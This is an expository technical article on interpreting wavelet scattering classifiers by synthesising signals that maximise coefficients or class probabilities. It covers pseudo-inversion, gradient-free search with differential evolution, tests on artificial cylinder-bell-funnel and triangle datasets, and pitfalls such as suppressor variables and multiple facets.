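Reconstructions of an abstract painting from a deep layer of an image classifier had the right texture, but the corners, edges and colours were in different places each time. In a reconstruction from a later layer, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph. Such reconstructions are useful for finding what a whole list of coefficients leaves undetermined, but they do not isolate the contribution of one coefficient.

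### The objective of pseudo-inversion

Pseudo-inversion asks directly for the signal that makes a chosen coefficient large. Weber minimises

μ‖x‖² − Σ yₚSₚ(x)

where ‖x‖ is the signal's length, Sₚ(x) is a coefficient and yₚ is its target. For a single coefficient, one target is 1 and the rest are 0. The size penalty μ is 0.00001, which Weber chose because it gave signals with values around 1.

The choice of μ affects the best signal's amplitude but not its shape. Suppose a signal of norm 1 has a coefficient of a. Scaling it to norm c multiplies the coefficient by c, so the objective becomes μc² − ca. This is lowest at c = a/(2μ), where it equals −a²/(4μ). The best shape is therefore the one with the largest a, and halving μ doubles its amplitude. If the search stops early, though, the shape it finds may still depend on μ.

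The obvious alternative is to match the targets, by minimising

μ‖x‖² + Σ (Sₚ(x) − yₚ)²

The two problems do not always have equivalent minima, although Weber says they do. Expanding the square gives an extra term, Sₚ(x)², which penalises every large coefficient in the sum, including those whose target is 0. If the sum contains only one coefficient, with a target of 1, the best length gives a total of μ/(a² + μ), so the shape with the largest a is again optimal. With more coefficients, the two problems have different solutions.

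The two overlapping linear filters from the previous section, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), show how much the results of matching and maximising alignment differ. For targets of 1 and 0, matching with a very small penalty gives a signal close to the (−2.14, 2.86) found in that section. Maximising alignment gives a multiple of (0.6, 0.8), because the second filter's response has a target of 0 and so does not count towards the alignment.

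Mahendran and Vedaldi prefer alignment for a similar reason when they visualise object detectors built on HOG, a hand-designed image descriptor. Like the weights on scattering coefficients, a detector's weights include negative values that no image can produce. Maximising the detector's score takes these values into account.

As a check, Weber applied pseudo-inversion to an ordinary wavelet coefficient at 48.2 Hz and recovered the wavelet almost exactly. But some of the recovered signal's coefficients at 57.4 Hz were larger than those at 48.2 Hz, because Weber's scaling gives higher-frequency wavelets a greater length. The signal that maximises one coefficient can therefore have other coefficients that are larger.

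### Patterns for zeroth-order and first-order coefficients

Weber ran the searches with differential evolution, a derivative-free method, on signals of 128 samples. For a zeroth-order coefficient, the result was the averaging window, centred on the coefficient's position.

For a first-order coefficient at a low frequency, the resulting signal was the wavelet itself. At higher frequencies, it was several overlapping copies of the wavelet, and with wavelets made from derivatives of a Gaussian, it became a sine wave that faded in and out. The averaging window explains the difference. Suppose we replace a single copy with four copies that don't overlap, each at half the amplitude. The squared length is unchanged (4 × ¼ = 1), but the coefficient doubles (4 × ½ = 2), as long as the window gives all four copies about the same weight. Low-frequency wavelets are so wide that only one copy fits in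 the window.

The sign of these patterns is arbitrary, since a signal and its negative have the same coefficient. Weber flipped the sign where necessary to make the plots easier to compare. If the copies don't overlap, each can have either sign, so four copies give 16 equally good signals. For Morlet wavelets, which are complex oscillations under a smooth bump, the patterns were often phase-shifted versions of the wavelet, with peaks where the wavelet crosses zero. Mexican hat patterns were often close to zero at the wavelet's central peak, perhaps because more copies fit when they are slightly displaced.

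The exact positions of the peaks therefore say little about the coefficient. Its frequency and the width of the pattern are more reliable.

### Patterns for second-order coefficients

With Morlet wavelets, the second-order patterns generally oscillated at the first wavelet's frequency, and their strength rose and fell at the second's. For first frequencies of 203 to 238 Hz and second frequencies of 24 to 51 Hz, the patterns had roughly three bursts. A higher first frequency made the oscillation inside each burst faster, and a higher second frequency brought the bursts closer together.

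Some patterns also contained energy well above and below the first frequency, which Weber calls an inconsistent feature. Some of this energy is probably a normal effect of varying a tone's strength. A 171 Hz tone that swells and fades 88.4 times a second also contains frequencies of 82.6 and 259.4 Hz, the difference and sum of 171 and 88.4.

Real-valued wavelets generally did not follow the rule. When both wavelets were first derivatives of a Gaussian, most of the activity was on the left of the pattern and the right was nearly empty. The second wavelet has a positive half and a negative half, but its input consists of absolute values, which cannot be negative. For example, if a filter computes a − b and the input has length 1, the largest absolute result is 1.41, from (0.71, −0.71). If a and b cannot be negative, the largest is 1, from (1, 0) or (0, 1), so one of the two numbers has to be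 zero. This explains why the patterns are lopsided but not why the activity is on the left, since (0, 1) gives the same result as (1, 0).

Mexican hat patterns were closer to the Morlet ones. They had similar but usually much fainter side bursts, and their activity was concentrated in narrow lines at particular times.

### Second-order coefficients as derivatives

We can work out what a second-order coefficient measures for real wavelets that are derivatives of a smooth bump. The Mexican hat, for example, is the negative second derivative of a Gaussian, so filtering a signal with it is the same as smoothing the signal with the Gaussian and then differentiating twice, apart from the sign and a scale factor.

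Let g be the signal after the first wavelet. The transform takes |g| and applies the second wavelet, which smooths and differentiates again. If the second wavelet is a first derivative, the result before smoothing is

|g|′ = sgn(g) · g′

where sgn(g) is the sign of g. If the second wavelet is a second derivative, it is

|g|″ = sgn(g) · g″ + 2 Σᵢ |g′(tᵢ)| δ(t − tᵢ)

g crosses zero at the times tᵢ, and δ is an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1. The spikes appear because |g| has a sharp corner wherever g changes sign. Weber's main formula omits the factor of 2, but the derivation in the dissertation's appendix includes it.

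When both wavelets are Mexican hats, g is the smoothed second derivative of the signal, or roughly its curvature, so g′ and g″ are the smoothed third and fourth derivatives. Between zero crossings of g, the coefficient depends on the fourth derivative, with a sign set by the second derivative. At the crossings, it depends on the size of the third derivative.

With a sudden jump, for example, the smoothed signal curves upwards just before it and downwards just after, so g crosses zero steeply at the jump and the formula puts a large spike there. This fits the choice of the Mexican hat for Saito and Weber's data, where each class of signal has at least one jump.

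Neither term alone explains the coefficient, because the two can cancel. If g = sin t, the first term contributes an area of −2 over each half-cycle, and the spike at each zero crossing adds 2. A slow second wavelet smooths over many half-cycles, so its response to a steady oscillation is almost zero, but a fast one can respond to the individual corners.

The formula also doesn't identify the signal that maximises the coefficient, because the transform then smooths the result, takes another absolute value and averages. It doesn't cover Morlet wavelets either, where the absolute value removes a phase instead of a sign. For those wavelets, the patterns found by search are the better guide.

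### From one coefficient to a classifier

A classifier may combine dozens of coefficients, and adding up their patterns in proportion to their weights can give a low-scoring signal because each pattern's sign is arbitrary. Suppose a classifier adds two coefficients, |x₁| and |0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂|, with equal weights of 1. Their patterns are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each with either sign. Adding the patterns and rescaling to length 1 gives a signal that scores 1.79, the maximum for that length. Subtracting one from the other and rescaling gives a signal that scores only 0.89. With 24 patterns there are about 8.4 million combinations of relative signs, before considering phases and displaced copies.

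Negative weights cause a different problem. If the weights in this example are 1 and −1, the best signal of length 1 is (0.8, −0.6) or its negative. Both set the second coefficient to exactly zero, so neither contains any of the second pattern, added or subtracted. When a coefficient has a negative weight, its pattern shows what to avoid, and there are usually many ways to avoid it.

Weber targeted two second-order coefficients at once, with well-separated frequencies and positions 54 milliseconds apart. The result showed two distinct bursts, so single patterns can remain recognisable when they hardly overlap, but a non-target coefficient became larger than the targets. Doubling one target had a less clear effect than with first-order coefficients.

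In a classifier trained on sonar signals, the important coefficients were much closer together. Weber looked for the signal that best matched the weights for one class. Two of the paths involved had first frequencies of 12.3 and 13.8 Hz and a second frequency of 31.0 Hz. The largest coefficients of the resulting signal had the same first frequencies but a second frequency of 9.74 Hz, where the classifier's weights were zero. Anyone who looked up the patterns for those coefficients would have been studying paths that the classifier does not use.

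A single pattern is most useful when one coefficient accounts for most of the difference between two class scores. To check this, the user can multiply the difference between the two classes' weights for each coefficient by how much that coefficient typically varies in the data. If one product is much larger than the others, that coefficient's pattern is worth examining. If many products are similar in size, the search has to use the whole classifier.

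## Searching without gradients for the signal that reveals a class

Gradient ascent is the natural first choice for searching through the scattering transform and the classifier together, since software can differentiate every step. Weber tried stochastic gradient descent, BFGS (which also estimates how the gradient changes) and a package called PDFO to find signals that maximise scattering coefficients, but gave up because none converged in a reasonable time. Saito and Weber cite this as their reason for choosing a derivative-free search. Other researchers do get useful results by running gradient descent through scattering transforms.

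### Why the gradient steps stalled

Weber suggests that the most likely explanation is that the gradient jumps wherever the filtered signal changes sign. A signal that maximises a scattering coefficient usually oscillates, so its filtered version crosses zero many times. Each gradient step moves some of these crossings and reverses the sign of the gradient there, so the next step uses different signs. The search then has to find the right combination of signs, and the gradient at one combination is a poor guide to the others. Weber found that runs often got stuck around saddle points, where the slope is zero but the objective still improves in some directions.

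A sign flip does more harm when the search is lowering an absolute value than when it is raising one. Suppose the objective is to maximise |x₁| − |x₂|, starting from (0.5, 0.05) with a step size of 0.1. x₁ rises to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and never comes near zero, but x₂ alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 and never settles at its best value of 0. A step size of 0.001 would nearly stop the bouncing but make x₁ rise 100 times more slowly. The flip can also make BFGS take a tiny step, because if the slope jumps by 2 over a distance of 0.001, BFGS estimates a curvature of 2,000.

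Second-order coefficients contain subtractions like this one because the second wavelet has negative parts and multiplies a list of absolute values. Negative weights in the classifier also introduce subtractions. First-order coefficients only add absolute values, so their gradients push the filtered signal away from zero. These coefficients can still have a separate local maximum for each pattern of signs.

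PDFO does not quite fit this account, because it uses no gradients. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) describes it as an interface to Michael Powell's solvers, which fit a simple model to the objective's values at several points and move to where the model predicts an improvement. A smooth model fits a sharp corner badly, so PDFO's failure is compatible with Weber's explanation. But the problem may have been hard for any search that improves one candidate at a time. Weber gives no step sizes or final objective values for the failed runs, so it is difficult to tell which explanation is right.

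### Gradient descent that works

Lostanlen and Hecker (2019), in *The Shape of RemiXXXes to Come*, applied gradient descent directly to a waveform to compose music. They computed the scattering coefficients of a recording, started from noise with a similar spectrum, and adjusted the noise until its coefficients approached those of the recording. Each update added 0.9 times the previous one, a technique called momentum, and the step size adapted during the search. They stopped after 50 steps. A clip of a few seconds took less than a minute on a personal computer.

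Several later works do much the same. *Scale Dependencies and Self-Similar Models with Wavelet Scattering Spectra* (2022) turns white noise into signals with chosen scattering statistics, using L-BFGS-B, a variant of the BFGS method that failed for Weber. *Musical Metamerism with Time–Frequency Scattering* (2026) also backpropagates gradients to the waveform, to make sounds that differ from an original but share its scattering coefficients.

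In *SCRAPL*, Mitcheltree, Lostanlen and colleagues (2026) used scattering gradients to train a neural network that receives a sound and sets the controls of a synthesiser to reproduce it. The training error is the squared distance between the scattering coefficients of the two sounds, and its gradient passes back through the synthesiser to the network's weights. The full gradient is demanding to compute because it requires every scattering path, so their method picks one path at random for each step. If every path is equally likely, the average of these single-path gradients equals the full gradient. Running averages kept separately for each path reduce the noise.

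Mitcheltree and colleagues tested their method on a synthesiser with two controls that builds textures out of randomly placed grains of sound. Training with the full scattering transform gave about a quarter of the error of the best alternative that used neither scattering nor the correct control settings, but it took so much computation that they ran it only once. Their method, which needs less computation, gave about two fifths of that alternative's error, averaged over 20 runs.

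Training with these gradients can be unstable. *Learning to Solve Inverse Problems for Perceptual Sound Matching* (2023) reports that weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, and a cap on gradient size together reduced errors by up to half. Both measures were meant to counter unusually large updates, which otherwise caused oscillation around local minima. It is unclear whether sign flips produced those updates.

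### How far the findings conflict

The sound-matching results contradict the general claim that scattering gradients are too discontinuous to be useful, but they do not show that gradient descent would have solved Weber's problem, which differed in several ways.

Lostanlen and Hecker used complex Morlet wavelets, whose gradients contain a gradually changing phase instead of a sign. This probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Weber also used Morlet wavelets and does not say that the reported failure occurs only with real ones.

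The objective may matter more. Suppose the search matches |x| to a target of 1 by minimising (|x| − 1)². The slope is 2(|x| − 1) times the sign of x, so it shrinks smoothly to zero as x approaches 1 or −1. Even with a target of 0, where |x| has its corner, the error is x², which is smooth. When the search matches coefficients, the remaining error multiplies every jump in the gradient, so the jumps fade as the match improves, whereas they stay at full size when the search maximises a coefficient.

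Lostanlen and Hecker point out that their problem can have many local minima, and they accept any result that sounds similar to the original. But Weber wanted the best shape for a coefficient, so a local optimum could be misleading. The network in *SCRAPL* also had an easier task because its synthesisers had between 2 and 14 controls, whereas Weber's search could change all 128 samples independently.

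Weber's own results suggest that the gradients contain useful information. For second-order coefficients with complex wavelets, the gradients resembled the signals that the derivative-free search found, which Weber calls "somewhat surprising". To compare the methods fairly, someone would need to run gradient descent with momentum on Weber's objective, from many starting signals and with as much computing time as the derivative-free search. Until then, Weber's finding is best read as a report that three standard optimisers failed on one kind of problem.

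### Differential evolution

The method that worked for Weber was differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate signals and improves them by combining them. To minimise an objective h, it works as follows.

1. Create the starting candidates and compute h for each.
2. Mutation: for each candidate X, pick three others, A, B and C, at random and compute V = A + F(B − C), where F is a number that sets the size of the change.
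3. Crossover: build a trial candidate Y by taking each entry from X with probability r and from V otherwise.
4. Replacement: if h(Y) is lower than h(X), put Y in the place of X. Otherwise keep X and draw new values of F and r for it at random.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For example, let h(x) = |x₁ − 3| + |x₂ − 1|, and let X be (0, 2), with an h of 4. If A = (1, 1), B = (4, 3), C = (2, 2) and F = 0.5, then V = (2, 1.5). Suppose crossover takes the first entry from V and the second from X. The trial candidate is (2, 2), which has an h of 2, so it replaces X. This objective has corners at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, but they don't affect the method because it only compares two values to see which is lower. The steps also shrink automatically, because candidates start far apart and differences such as B − C get smaller as they gather around good solutions.

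Weber adapted the method to signals by representing each candidate as its discrete cosine transform, which writes a signal as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. If one candidate equals 1 at every sample and another equals −1, crossover between samples could produce 1, −1, −1, 1, which is far rougher than either parent. Crossover between cosine waves can only return one of the parents, because they differ in a single number, the strength of the constant wave. Mutation is the same in both representations because the transform is linear, so the benefit must come from crossover. Individual runs varied, but the cosine version converged faster on average.

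The search starts from random signals with more energy at low frequencies. Weber drew a random number for each frequency k and divided it by (k + 1)^α, with α chosen at random between 0.5 and 3. At k = 63, the divisor ranges from 8 (α = 0.5) to 262,144 (α = 3). The wavelets hardly respond to the highest frequencies, so the search would take a long time to remove any noise there. Saito and Weber started from pink noise, whose power is inversely proportional to frequency, partly because many natural signals have that spectrum. A faint ripple in a result may be left over from the starting signal if the classifier barely responds to it.

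Weber also added fresh noise to the worst fifth of the candidates every four minutes, about the time a search for one second-order coefficient took to converge. Weber says this guarantees eventual convergence, but in a run of limited length it only gives the search more chances to leave a local optimum. Saito and Weber acknowledge that convergence is hard to prove for population-based methods.

### From labelled signals to a pattern for each class

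Saito and Weber presented their method at a signal-processing workshop in 2025. It has three steps.

1. Compute the second-order scattering coefficients S(x) of every training signal.
2. Train a logistic regression on these coefficients with the Lasso penalty. This gives each class k a constant αₖ and a list of weights βₖ, most of them zero.
3. For each class, use differential evolution to find the signal that minimises

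1/pₖ(x) + μ‖x‖₁ + ν‖∇x‖₂

Here pₖ is the softmax of the class scores αₖ + βₖ · S(x). The term ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the signal's absolute values, and ‖∇x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring samples. The numbers μ and ν set the strength of the two penalties.

The Lasso produces zeros because its pull towards zero does not weaken as a weight gets smaller. Suppose the training error for a single weight grows as half the squared distance from its best value, b. Adding a penalty of 0.5 times the weight's absolute value moves the best weight from 2 to 1.5 if b = 2, and from 0.3 to exactly 0 if b = 0.3. This selection of coefficients is important when there are 1,078 of them and only 300 training signals.

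The ‖x‖₁ penalty favours signals that are zero most of the time, and the ‖∇x‖₂ penalty favours smooth ones. Saito and Weber say both penalties are needed for the search as well as for readability, because without them the objective is too rough for differential evolution to converge.

The penalties also affect which signal the search favours when several give the same class probability. For example, a flat block of height 6 and width 64 has a penalty of 384μ + 8.5ν. Two separate blocks of the same height, each five samples wide, that mark where the wide block starts and ends have a total penalty of 60μ + 12ν. If both signals received the same class probability, the search would favour the narrow blocks unless ν were more than about 92 times μ. A pattern confined to the edges may therefore mean that the classifier responds to edges, or that filling in the middle would have increased the penalty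 too much.

### Cylinders, bells and funnels

The first test used a standard set of artificial signals, each 128 samples long. Every signal is active between a random start a and a random end b and has one of three shapes:

| Class | Value between a and b, before noise |
|---|---|
| Cylinder | 6 + η |
| Bell | (6 + η)(i − a)/(b − a) |
| Funnel | (6 + η)(b − i)/(b − a) |

Here i is the sample number, and η is a normally distributed number with standard deviation 1 that varies the height from signal to signal. Every sample also receives independent noise with the same standard deviation. A cylinder jumps up, stays level and jumps down; a bell climbs gradually and drops; and a funnel jumps up and declines gradually. The shape starts between samples 16 and 32 and lasts between 32 and 96 samples.

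Saito and Weber trained a classifier on 100 signals per class, with 1,078 coefficients (7 × 14 × 11) for each signal. It correctly classified about 99% of 3,000 new signals.

The activity in the synthesised signals was concentrated around the edges. The bell's pattern was near the end, where bells drop, and the funnel's was near the beginning, where funnels jump up. The cylinder's had activity in both places. This agrees with how Saito and Weber built the classes, and the signals are much easier to read than the list of weights.

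The classifier more likely tells bells from funnels by the position of the sudden edge than by whether the signal drops or rises there. Second-order coefficients are the same for a signal and its negative, so the classifier cannot distinguish a drop from 6 to 0 from a rise from −6 to 0. The position does differ between the classes, because a funnel always jumps up between samples 16 and 32, while a bell drops somewhere between 48 and 128. The weights of a similar classifier that Weber trained earlier support this reading. The largest were all negative, and Weber summarised a bell as mostly a signal without a spike at the front, and a funnel as one without a spike towards the back.

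### Shuffling the positions

Weber had already tested how much the classifier relied on position, though the 2025 paper does not mention the experiment. In a second version of the dataset, each signal was shifted by a random amount, and whatever passed the end reappeared at the beginning. The table gives the accuracy on 3,000 new signals after training on 100 signals per class.

| Input to the classifier | Original positions | Shuffled positions |
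|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | 94.7% | 47.1% |
| Fourier magnitudes | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| Second-order scattering, Mexican hat wavelet | 99.83% | 71.2% |

The scattering classifier still separated cylinders from the other two classes with 96.8% accuracy. Among the bells and funnels that it did not misclassify as cylinders, its accuracy was only 60.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that always recognised cylinders and guessed between bells and funnels would score 66.7% overall, not far below the 71.2% that Weber measured.

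Weber thought that the classifier would have to use the difference in slope once position was no help. A symmetry in the transform makes that very hard. A funnel is a bell reversed in time, and the Mexican hat wavelet is symmetric, so reversing a signal only reverses the order of the seven coefficients for each path, apart from small effects of subsampling. If the signal can start anywhere, each coefficient then has almost the same average for bells as for funnels. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the coefficients, and when two equally common classes have equal averages, the best weights for telling them apart are zero. A classifier that could compare neighbouring positions might detect whether the jump comes before or after the slope, but this one only adds up a separate contribution from each position.

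The scattering transform tolerates small shifts, but this experiment moved signals by up to their whole length, so the drop in accuracy does not contradict its stability. The patterns from 2025 should therefore be read as showing where the edges of each class tend to lie in this dataset, and the bell's pattern should not be taken as a general description of bells. The shuffled version also needed more data. With ten training signals per class, scattering scored 47.3% on it, below the 56.8% for Fourier magnitudes.

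For both versions, Weber also used pseudo-inversion to look for signals that matched the class weights. On the original version, the cylinder's signal roughly marked both edges, the bell's rose from left to right, and the funnel's was more active towards the front. The bell's and funnel's signals also contained a lot of high-frequency activity, which Weber attributed to the wide averaging window.

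When Weber passed these signals back through the transform, the bell's coefficients only vaguely resembled its weights. Nearly all of those weights were negative, so the search had few features to aim for and mostly had to avoid them. The funnel's coefficients matched its weights most closely. On the shuffled version, none of the three signals had a clear waveform, as one would expect if the classifier had learned little about two of the classes.

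The signals from 2025 are easier to read than those from 2021, but Saito and Weber changed both the objective and the penalties. The improvement could come from the new objective, which uses class probabilities and so takes the other classes into account, or from the new penalties, which suppress everything except a few smooth bumps. Running the new objective with the old penalty would help separate the two effects.

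### Triangles and a missing component

The second test was a harder problem from a 1984 textbook on decision trees, with the signals extended from 21 to 128 samples. It uses three triangles of height 6. The first is

h₁(i) = max(6 − |i − 43|/7, 0)

which peaks at sample 43. The triangles h₂ and h₃ have the same shape and peak at samples 64 and 85. Each signal mixes two triangles in random proportions u and 1 − u, with u between 0 and 1, and adds noise of standard deviation 1.

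| Class | Signal before noise | Missing triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u h₁ + (1 − u) h₂ | h₃ |
| 2 | u h₁ + (1 − u) h₃ | h₂ |
| 3 | u h₂ + (1 − u) h₃ | h₁ |

With the same settings as before, the classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on 1,000 new signals per class. Some errors are unavoidable because the classes meet at the extremes. When u is 0.95, signals from classes 1 and 2 are both almost pure h₁. Before noise is added, they differ by at most 0.15 at any sample.

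The synthesised signal for class 1 had its energy around the peaks of h₁ and h₂, and the signal for class 3 around those of h₂ and h₃. The signal for class 2 did not have its energy concentrated around h₂. Saito and Weber conclude that the absence of h₂ marks this class. They argue that energy around h₁ and h₃ would have led to confusion with the other two classes, and suggest looking for feature "suppressors" as well as features.

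The formulas support part of this. Between samples 43 and 85, a class 2 signal without noise is a straight line that always passes through 3 at sample 64, so it has no corner there, although it is not small. Signals from the other two classes have a corner at that sample, and the Mexican hat responds to corners.

The argument about confusion is less convincing because it applies to every class. Class 1 shares h₁ with class 2 and h₂ with class 3, yet its pattern includes both. Timing may explain the difference. The peaks for class 1 are both early and those for class 3 are both late, so each pair is close together. The peaks for class 2 are far apart, and each is close to another class's peak.

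A gap in a synthesised signal is also weak evidence by itself, because the ‖x‖₁ penalty pushes every sample towards zero unless activity there raises the class probability enough. To check whether h₂ counts against class 2, one could add a small copy of it to the synthesised signal and to real class 2 signals and see whether the class probability falls. The result would be more persuasive if adding h₁ or h₃ had a smaller effect.

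### The 99.99% figure

Saito and Weber also say that each synthesised triangular signal gave an "essentially perfect classification rate of 99.99%". This is almost certainly the class probability that the classifier gave to the synthesised signal, not an accuracy that can be compared with the 88.9%. Accuracy on the three synthesised signals could only be 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, and on the 3,000 test signals a single error would already lower it to 99.97%. The search was designed to make this probability high, so the figure shows that the optimisation succeeded, but not that the patterns help to classify new signals.

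The paper gives no values for μ and ν, which Saito and Weber adjusted by hand, but the figure offers a clue about the penalties. Both penalties are proportional to the signal's amplitude, and the signal's contribution to the score gap is roughly proportional to it too. Suppose that contribution is about 10 at a probability of 0.9999. A signal 1% larger would widen the gap by 0.1 and lower 1/pₖ by about 0.00001. At the best amplitude, the penalties must rise by the same amount, so together they total only about 0.001. If the search did converge, the choice of shape depended on differences in about the third or fourth decimal place of the objective. It would therefore be useful to know whether repeated runs agree and how the patterns change when μ and ν are halved or doubled.

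Saito and Weber show one signal per class and do not examine whether it is the only good one. Every best signal has an equally good negative, because reversing the sign leaves the second-order coefficients and both penalties unchanged. There may also be less trivial alternatives, such as patterns at different positions, which could reveal more than a change of sign does.

Both datasets are artificial, so the investigator knows from their formulas what to expect. That makes them suitable for a first test, but it also makes it easy to find a plausible interpretation of the results. A logistic regression on the raw samples classified the cylinders, bells and funnels with 94.7% accuracy, and its weights can be plotted directly as a waveform.

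### A faster solver

Saito and Weber mention preliminary experiments in which another derivative-free package, PRIMA, gave similar results to differential evolution about ten times faster. PRIMA is a "reference implementation for Powell's methods", according to its full name in *Quadratic Envelope Search for Evaluation-Efficient Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026), so it belongs to the same family of solvers as PDFO, which had failed for Weber in 2021. Since then the objective had gained a smoothness penalty and the software had improved, and either change could explain the better result. PRIMA's success suggests that the earlier failures were not entirely due to the scattering transform.

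They also plan to try methods that follow a single candidate and estimate its gradient from values of the objective. Such an estimate can smooth over a corner. For example, the slope of |x| at x = 0.02 is 1, but comparing the values 0.1 to either side gives (0.12 − 0.08)/0.2 = 0.2, which reflects the nearby corner. The distance between the comparison points must also be chosen, because too small a distance brings back the jumps and too large a one hides real detail. No published follow-up appears to have compared these solvers with each other or with ordinary gradient descent.

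## Reading a synthesised pattern without overinterpreting it

A synthesised input shows that this model gives it a high response and that, for this model, something in it separates the class from competing classes. It doesn't establish what the class itself looks like, and with real data nobody has formulas like the ones behind Saito and Weber's artificial signals to check it against.

A pattern that maximises a class's probability doesn't necessarily show what members of the class look like. Whatever makes a hartebeest resemble an impala is typical of hartebeests but doesn't help a classifier tell the two apart. A feature can also separate a class from its rivals without being typical of it, as with the triangular signals, which the classifier seemed to recognise by a missing component.

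### Activity in a sensor that carries no signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two sensors that record brain activity. Sensor 1 records a source s, which differs between two experimental conditions, plus a disturbance d such as the heartbeat. Sensor 2 records only the disturbance:

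x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

For example, suppose the source is 1 in the first condition and −1 in the second, and the two conditions occur equally often. The source then has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the disturbance is independent of the source and normally distributed, with the same mean and variance.

A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ is right 84% of the time. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s, so a classifier that uses both sensors is always right. The best weights for the first condition are therefore (1, −1), and the preferred input of length 1 is (0.71, −0.71). Sensor 2 behaves identically in both conditions, but someone who thought this input showed what the first condition typically looks like would conclude that the condition lowers the activity at sensor 2. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, because it improves the prediction only by cancelling noise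 in another variable.

| Disturbance | Recording in the first condition | Score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | 3.61 |

All three recordings are possible and have the same score. A search that limits or penalises length favours the first recording, because no shorter input reaches that score. The second recording is the average for the first condition.

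For a linear model there is a simple correction, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. Sensor 1 has a variance of 2, sensor 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1, so the result is

(2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

This is the true pattern, with the source in sensor 1 and nothing in sensor 2. Each entry is the covariance between one sensor and the score. More generally, Haufe and colleagues prove that if we write the data as a pattern times the score, plus a remainder uncorrelated with the score, the pattern must be the covariance matrix times the weights, divided by the variance of the score (here 1).

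An investigator has to look at the data as well as the weights to know whether a correction is needed. If the two sensors were uncorrelated and equally variable, the covariance matrix would only rescale the weights. The pattern would be (1, −1), and low activity at sensor 2 really would be associated with a high score, but the classifier and its preferred input would be the same as before.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In a second example from the same paper, the class averages differ by 3 in the first channel and not at all in the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the second 0.04, and the weighted sum 0.92.

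Suppressors can occur at particular times as well as in particular sensors. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity just before the stimulus, and so give large weights to the intervals before and after it. A synthesised waveform would then show activity before the stimulus, even though that activity is not part of the response.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. If normal blood pressure rises with age, the synthesised high-risk patient would be young with high blood pressure, even though the disease is no more common among the young. An image classifier can use lighting and weather in photographs the same way.

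Without sensor 2, accuracy falls from 100% to 84%, so the sensor does matter to the model. It is still a mistake to conclude that the class shows up in sensor 2's readings, and deleting the sensor does not expose that mistake.

Researchers use the covariance correction in practice. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, trained linear classifiers on connections between brain regions and applied the correction before interpreting the weights.

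### Why the correction does not carry over to nonlinear models

The correction works because a linear model applies the same weights to every input. A nonlinear model's gradient changes from input to input, so there is no single set of weights to multiply.

We can still compute the covariance between each input value and the score, but it may miss what the model uses. Suppose an input x is 2 or −2, equally often, for one class and always 0 for the other, and the score is |x|. The input determines the class, yet its covariance with the score is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel. Second-order scattering coefficients also ignore a signal's sign, so if recordings came with either polarity equally often, a score computed from these coefficients would have zero covariance with every time sample.

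The correction does apply one step later, between the coefficients and the score, because that part of the model is linear. Multiplying the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the coefficients shows which coefficients tend to be high when the score is high. But the result is a list of coefficients, and there may be no signal that produces it. An investigator could use the list as the target of a pseudo-inversion, but the resulting signal would describe how the class differs from the others in the data. It would not be one synthesised to maximise the class probability.

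*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) left the definition of an important feature in nonlinear settings to future work. Haufe and colleagues describe two later extensions of the correction. PatternGAM is for models that add up a separate curve for each feature, and PatternLocal explains individual predictions. Both avoid assigning importance to suppressors under stated conditions, and they did better than earlier methods on nonlinear test data. However, they assign importance to the features of existing data, so they do not turn a synthesised input into a typical one.

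A large experiment on an image network suggests that separating a class can be very different from representing it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of a ResNet50 to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses. For each object, they then collected images without the object that the classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to detect those. The training data for the second classifiers contained no real examples of the object labelled as such. When tested on images with and without the object, they still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the original classifiers and 50% for guessing.

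The two sets of weights also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. The weights for "sink" and "toilet", objects often found in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44. Much of the information the ordinary classifiers used therefore probably came from the object's surroundings. An image synthesised from such weights might show a paddock as prominently as a horse, but it would be a mistake to call the paddock part of the network's representation of a horse.

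### One optimum among several

Even a correct reading of one synthesised input may be incomplete, because a unit or class can respond to several different things, which researchers call facets. Suppose a unit's response is the larger of x₁ and 0.9x₂, and the input vector (x₁, x₂) has a length of at most 1. The best input is (1, 0), with a response of 1, but (0, 1) is a separate local maximum with a response of 0.9. If the search starts from a random direction with both coordinates positive, it ends at (1, 0) about 53% of the time and at (0, 1) otherwise. An investigator who runs the search ten times and keeps only the input with the highest response will almost never report the second facet.

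*Feature Visualization* gives a good example from GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The synthesised image for one unit had two eyes and downward-curving edges, so the unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Further images, made to differ from the first, included some without eyes and one with upward curves, but they all shared the texture of fur. The dataset images that activated the unit most strongly also suggested that it detects this texture, and one of them showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

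One way to find more facets is to vary the starting point. *Feature Visualization* describes how Nguyen, Yosinski and collaborators searched the dataset for varied examples and started one optimisation from each, with limited success. Wei and colleagues instead clustered the training images' activations and synthesised an input for each cluster's centre. Clustering can separate footballs from tennis balls if the network represents them differently, but it finds only the kinds of input that the dataset contains.

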